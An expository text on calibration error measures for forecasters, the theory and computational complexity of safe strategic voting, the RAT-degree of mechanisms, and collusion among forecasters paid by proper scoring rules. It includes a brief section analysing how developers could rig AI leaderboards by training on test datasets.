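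The conflict largely disappears if a little random noise affects each day's true probability and the forecaster sees the resulting probability before she reports. For this setting, Qiao and Zhao propose subsampled step calibration. It adds up xₜ − pₜ over all days with a forecast at or below a threshold, takes the largest absolute total across thresholds, and averages that total over random subsets of days. If the noise has size c, the error of honest forecasts is at most √log(1/c) times the lowest achievable error, up to a constant factor and a small additive term. When events are independent, the ratio is at most a constant even without noise.

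Hartline and colleagues' measure, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), makes honesty exactly optimal, but only when the events are independent and the forecasts are all made at once. ATB splits the forecasts into two groups at a threshold between 0 and 1. In each group, it squares the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events that happened. It then adds the two squares, divides by T², and averages the result over all thresholds.

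If the true probabilities are pₜ, the expected ATB is

ATB with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes + (1/T²) Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)

The first term is never negative, and it is zero for an honest forecaster. The second comes from chance variation in the outcomes. If the events are independent, their variances add up to the same total however the forecasts group them, so the forecaster's reports can't change this term. More familiar measures of squared error also divide by the number of forecasts in each group. The chance error then depends on the number of groups, and a forecaster can reduce it by putting all the events in one group.

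A misreport may still have the same expected score as an honest forecast. If two patients have a 20% and an 80% chance of being ill, honest forecasts have an expected ATB of 0.08, and so does forecasting 50% for both. The false forecasts aren't safe, because they score better than honest ones if exactly one patient is ill and worse otherwise. Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty is the only optimum when the forecaster must choose a prediction method before the client draws a random sample of people.

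A forecaster who sees outcomes as she goes along can also offset earlier errors under ATB. In the three-day example, honest forecasts have an ATB of about 0.028, while the strategic ones still have zero.

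## What does the complexity of safe strategic voting tell us about forecasts?

A safe strategic vote is an insincere ballot that can help a voter and never hurts her, however many like-minded voters copy it. Voting theorists study how hard such ballots are to find. Some of their ideas help explain when forecasters can safely collude, though their theorems do not apply to proper scoring rules.

Most of the results concern positional scoring rules such as Borda. With m candidates, Borda gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to zero for last. Under k-approval, each of a voter's top k candidates gets one point. Plurality is 1-approval. Anti-plurality gives a point to everyone except the candidate in last place, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate.

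### Too few followers or too many

Slinko and White's *Non-dictatorial Social Choice Rules Are Safely Manipulable* introduced the model of safe strategic voting in 2008. In this model, one voter announces an insincere ballot. Voters with the same preferences as her may copy it or vote sincerely, and everyone else votes sincerely. The first voter knows everyone's preferences but not how many voters will copy her.

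*Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2013) gives a small example with the Borda rule. Two voters rank the candidates a, b, c, a third ranks them b, c, a, and a fourth ranks them c, b, a. If everyone votes sincerely, b wins with 5 points, ahead of a with 4 and c with 3. If one of the first two voters moves b to last place, all three candidates have 4 points, and a wins because ties go to the earlier letter. If both voters do this, their last choice, c, wins with 5 points.

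In that example, the danger is having too many followers. Slinko and White call this overshooting, and they call having too few undershooting. *The probability of safe manipulation* (Wilson and Reyhani, 2010) describes an election in which the same voters can do both. It has five candidates, and each ballot gives them 55, 39, 33, 21 and 0 points, from first place to last. Three voters hold each of the 120 possible rankings, and one extra voter ranks the candidates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

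Three voters rank the candidates 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, and one of them proposes voting 3, 5, 2, 4, 1 instead. The table shows each candidate's score minus the 10,656 points that all five would have without the extra voter.

| Voters who switch | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Candidate 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 39 | 33 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 22 | 51 | 49 | 42 | −16 | 2 |
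| 2 | −11 | 63 | 65 | 63 | −32 | 3 |
| 3 | −44 | 75 | 81 | 84 | −48 | 4 |

These voters prefer candidate 3 to candidate 1, and candidate 1 to candidates 2 and 4. The plan works only if exactly two of them carry it out.

Voters who rank the current winner last don't face this problem, because no other result could be worse for them. In the 2000 US presidential election, people who preferred Nader to Gore and Gore to Bush could safely have voted for Gore. Slinko and White note that Bush beat Gore by 537 votes in Florida, where 97,488 people voted for Nader.

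### Safe ballots exist under almost every voting rule

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, concerns rules for choosing one of at least three candidates. If every candidate can win and no single voter always decides the result, then in some election a voter can get a better result by voting insincerely. Slinko and White prove that under every such rule, there is an election in which a voter can do this safely. Her ballot improves the result even if nobody follows her, and the result is never worse than under sincere voting, no matter how many voters follow her.

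Part of the proof shows that an undershoot in one election implies a safe ballot in another. Suppose that only two voters share a ranking, and that switching to another ballot hurts them if one does it but helps them if both do. Now consider an election in which one of them sincerely holds the other ranking. Nobody else shares the remaining voter's ranking, so nobody can follow her, and by switching she moves from the bad result to the good one. Overshooting is harder to rule out, and most of the proof deals with it case by case.

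The theorem guarantees only that such an election exists. To see how common such elections are, Wilson and Reyhani calculated probabilities for three candidates and a very large electorate, treating every division of the voters among the six rankings as equally likely.

| Rule | Chance that insincere voting can help | Chance that it can help safely |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Borda | 50.2% | 34.7% |
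| Anti-plurality | 52.5% | 22.2% |

Anti-plurality has the highest chance of manipulation in this table but the lowest chance of safe manipulation. Under plurality with three candidates, every election that voters can manipulate also allows a safe manipulation.

### Checking a ballot and finding one

Hazon and Elkind, in *Complexity of Safe Strategic Voting* (2010), distinguish the computational problem of checking whether a given ballot is a safe strategic vote from that of deciding whether a voter has any such ballot.

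Checking whether a ballot is safe is easy if all votes count equally and the rule ignores voters' identities. The voter works out who would win with one follower, two followers and so on, up to the number of people who share her preferences. Finding a safe ballot is also easy with few candidates, because she can check every ranking. But with 20 candidates there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, too many to check one by one.

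Under k-approval, she can avoid this search. Hazon and Elkind show that a ballot is a safe strategic vote exactly when it produces a better winner if everyone with her preferences casts it, so she has to consider only that case. If she doesn't approve of the current winner, she can improve the result only by approving of someone she prefers to him and doesn't yet support. If she does approve of him, she has to withdraw her support and give the spare approvals to candidates who are too far behind to win.

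Sometimes there are no such candidates. Suppose three voters rank four candidates b, a, c, d and a fourth voter ranks them c, d, a, b. Under 2-approval, a and b tie with three points and a wins alphabetically. If one of the three approves of b and c instead, b wins. If all three do so, c wins with four points. Approving of d instead of c has the same problem. A fifth candidate whom nobody else approves of would make the manipulation safe, because even with all three approvals he would only tie with b and lose the tie.

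Weighted votes, such as those of shareholders, make checking harder. The voter now needs to know the combined weight of her followers, and 30 potential followers can have about a billion different combined weights. Finding a safe ballot under k-approval is still easy, because she needs to consider only the case where everyone follows.

The Bucklin rule counts first choices, then first and second choices together, and so on, until at least half the voters have included the same candidate. The candidate whom the most voters have included then wins. With weighted votes, checking a ballot under this rule is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP. Hazon and Elkind prove this with an election in which the like-minded voters prefer a to b and b to c. If they vote sincerely, b wins. If some of them switch to a particular ballot, the result depends on their combined weight:

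- Below a number K, b still wins.
- Above K, a wins.
- At exactly K, c wins.

The ballot is safe only if no group of followers has a combined weight of exactly K. If the weights are 3, 5 and 9, the ballot is safe when K = 10 but not when K = 12, because 3 + 9 = 12. With many large weights, deciding whether any group adds up to K is a standard hard problem.

Hazon and Elkind nevertheless give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a safe ballot under the Bucklin rule with weighted votes, if one exists. Finding a safe ballot can be easier than checking whether a given ballot is safe, because the algorithm needs only one safe ballot and can ignore those that are hard to judge. Under the Borda rule with weighted votes, both problems are coNP-hard, even with five candidates.

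These results depend on who might follow the strategic voter. If anyone who could benefit may follow, including voters with different preferences, checking whether a ballot is safe is coNP-hard, even for 3-approval with equally weighted votes.

### An algorithm for Borda elections

Hazon and Elkind didn't know how hard it is to find a safe ballot under the Borda rule when votes count equally. Ianovski, Yu and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Safe Manipulation under Scoring Rules* (2011), answered the question with a polynomial-time algorithm. Call the candidates whom the voter prefers to the current winner good, and those she likes less bad. The algorithm has four steps:

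1. Consider only ballots that place every good candidate above every bad one. If a safe strategic ballot breaks this rule, swapping the candidates concerned keeps it safe and strategic.
2. Find the lowest place for the current winner that still lets him stay ahead of every bad candidate, even if everyone follows. A standard matching algorithm assigns the bad candidates to places where they can't overtake him.
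3. With the current winner in that place, try each good candidate in first place. If one of them overtakes him when everyone follows, the ballot from step 2, with that candidate first, is a safe strategic vote.
4. Otherwise, move the current winner down one more place. Again try each good candidate in first place, and use the matching algorithm to look for a ballot on which no bad candidate ever wins, whatever the number of followers.

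In step 2, it is enough to consider the case where everyone follows, because each follower changes the gap between two candidates by the same amount. So a bad candidate who is still behind after the last follower switches was behind all along.

Ianovski and colleagues give an example with 20 voters that shows the first three steps. If everyone votes sincerely, b wins with 35 points, followed by a with 33 and c and d with 26 each. Four voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d, so for them a is good and c and d are bad.

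If all four voters move b to last place, he falls to 27 points. Whoever takes second place on their ballots then gets at least 30, so last place is too low for b. If they move him to third place, he has 31, and they can put c second because she reaches only 30, so the algorithm chooses third place for b. There, a beats him 33 to 31, so the ballot a, c, b, d is a safe strategic vote. The ballot a, d, c, b would also elect a if two of the voters cast it, but if all four did, d would win with 34 points.

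Step 4 needs to go only one place further. If a safe ballot ranks the current winner below that place, moving him up to it keeps the ballot safe. Any safe ballot that ranks him there also helps for some number of followers, because at some number a bad candidate overtakes him and, since the ballot is safe, a good candidate must win instead.

The search in step 4 is small because the Borda rule has equal point gaps between adjacent positions. If two good candidates could overtake the current winner, at least one of them would not be in first place, so the voter could move both that candidate and the current winner up by one. Each would gain one point per follower, so the good candidate would still overtake the winner, and step 3 would already have found a safe ballot. So at most one good candidate can overtake the winner, and the algorithm can try the good candidates one at a time.

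Ianovski and colleagues extend the method to rules where the gap between first and second place is at least as large as any other gap. The method also works if the largest gap is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest. A different argument covers rules that award only a fixed number of different scores. Ianovski and colleagues leave open whether some other positional scoring rule makes the problem hard.

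### How many other reports must a cautious agent know?

An agent may also be unsure what the others will report. Hartman and colleagues define the RAT-degree (for "risk-avoiding truthfulness") as the smallest number of other agents' reports she would have to know before she could have a safe and profitable manipulation. The manipulation has to be safe only against the reports she still doesn't know. If knowing every other agent's report wouldn't be enough, the degree is n, the number of agents.

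| Mechanism | RAT-degree |
|---|---|
| First-price auction | 0 |
| First-price auction with a percentage discount for the winner | 1 |
| Auction that charges a weighted average of the two highest bids | n − 1 |
| Second-price auction | n |
| Plurality voting | about n/2 |
| Anti-plurality voting with m candidates | about n/m |

The discount makes it risky to bid below the item's value, because winning with an honest bid is now profitable. But suppose the discount is 10%, the item is worth $90 to a bidder, and she knows that someone else will bid $95. An honest bid would lose, but if she bids $97, she either wins and pays $87.30 or loses and pays nothing. This is safe and profitable even if she knows nothing about the other bids.

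Under anti-plurality, a voter needs relatively little information to know that her least favourite candidate can't win. Suppose there are 100 voters and five candidates, and she knows that 21 people will vote against that candidate. The other 79 votes can't give each of the remaining four candidates 21 votes against, so at least one of them must have fewer. She can therefore safely vote against her second-least favourite instead.

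This reverses the earlier ranking, in which anti-plurality offered fewer safe manipulations than plurality. The two measures concern different risks. Slinko and White's voter knows everyone's preferences but not how many voters will copy her, while Hartman and colleagues' agent acts alone and doesn't know all the other reports.

The degree describes the best case for the manipulator, so a degree of one means only that knowing one other report is sometimes enough.

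### Rigging an AI leaderboard

AI leaderboards often combine a model's results on many datasets into one ranking. A developer can cheat by training a model on the test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate. Training on a dataset then works like paying a voter to move one candidate to the top of her ballot, which voting theorists call shift bribery.

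In their setting, this kind of cheating raises the developer's model without raising any rival. Training on another dataset therefore never lowers the model's rank, so the cheating can't overshoot as a strategic ballot can. The developer's problem is to choose the cheapest set of datasets that puts the model first.

That problem is NP-hard if the leaderboard uses the Borda rule or mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over datasets. But hardness gives little protection to a leaderboard with 24 datasets, because a computer can check all of the roughly 17 million possible selections. Gordienko and colleagues therefore also calculate how many datasets a developer would need.

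On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models in the data, the median model would need training on 22 tasks to come first by mean win rate, but only 13 to come first by mean score. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the medians are 44.5 and 16 subjects.

A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by average win rate, and the leading model beats 95% of the others on average while the developer's model beats half of them. Coming first on a dataset raises the developer's win rate there to 100%, so the developer's model must come first on about 90% of datasets to catch up. If the leaderboard instead averages test scores, and the leading model scores 70% while the developer's scores 40%, the developer's model can catch up by getting full marks on half of the datasets.

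*How Hard is Safe Bribery?* (2022) finds that, for common voting rules, safe bribery has the same computational complexity as ordinary bribery.

### Which ideas carry over to forecasts?

The voting theorems do not apply to proper scoring rules. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the possible results in any order. Forecasters all prefer more money and differ only in what they believe, so a principal can choose payments that make honesty best for each of them. For the same reason, the theorem does not apply even to the median rule, which selects one report much as an election selects a candidate. The complexity results do not apply either, because they depend on how points for each place add up across ballots.

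The table compares safe strategic voting with three forecasting problems from earlier sections. For the forecasters, "safe" means safe in every outcome.

| Agent | What she is unsure of | What she can gain | Does a safe misreport exist? | How hard is it to find? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter with like-minded followers | How many will follow | A winner she prefers | In some elections, under almost every rule | Easy for Borda with equal votes, coNP-hard with weighted votes |
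| Lone forecaster with coherent beliefs, strictly proper rule | The outcome | Money | No | Nothing to find |
| Coalition paid separately by a smooth, strictly proper rule for a yes/no event | The outcome | A larger total payment | Yes, whenever members disagree | Easy |
| Forecaster with contradictory answers to linked questions, continuous strictly proper rule | Which possible world is real | A better total score | Yes | Deciding whether answers contradict each other is NP-hard |

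The idea of followers applies most directly to collusion. Suppose three forecasters share their total payment under the quadratic rule. One believes the chance of rain is 0.2, and the other two believe it is 0.6. The first reports 0.4 and asks the others to do the same. The table shows how their total payment changes compared with honest reporting.

| Followers | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
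| None | +28 cents | −12 cents |
| One | +8 cents | +8 cents |
| Both | −12 cents | +28 cents |

The plan can fail because too few or too many people follow it, as in Wilson and Reyhani's election. The forecasters gain in both outcomes only if exactly one of the others switches.

When strictly proper scoring rules pay each forecaster separately, no joint misreport is safe for every number of coalition members who might carry it out. If only one does, then in at least one outcome she considers possible, the coalition earns less in total than if she had reported honestly. An intermediary who submits all the reports, like the web portal in the earlier section on averaging, removes this risk.

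Finding a safe change can also be easier than checking one when questions are linked. Checking an arbitrary set of changes can be hard, but a forecaster who spots one simple contradiction can correct it safely without understanding the rest of her forecasts.

We can apply the RAT-degree to forecasters if we judge each payment by the forecaster's own expectation. A strictly proper contract function has degree n, because honesty is best whatever the others report. A two-person contest on one yes/no event, in which the better score wins the prize, has degree 0. If a contestant thinks the event is more likely than not, claiming it is certain never lowers her chance of winning, whatever her rival reports, and sometimes raises it. With more contestants, claiming certainty can lower her chance, as in the earlier example where two rivals also claimed certainty and an honest report would have won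 more often.
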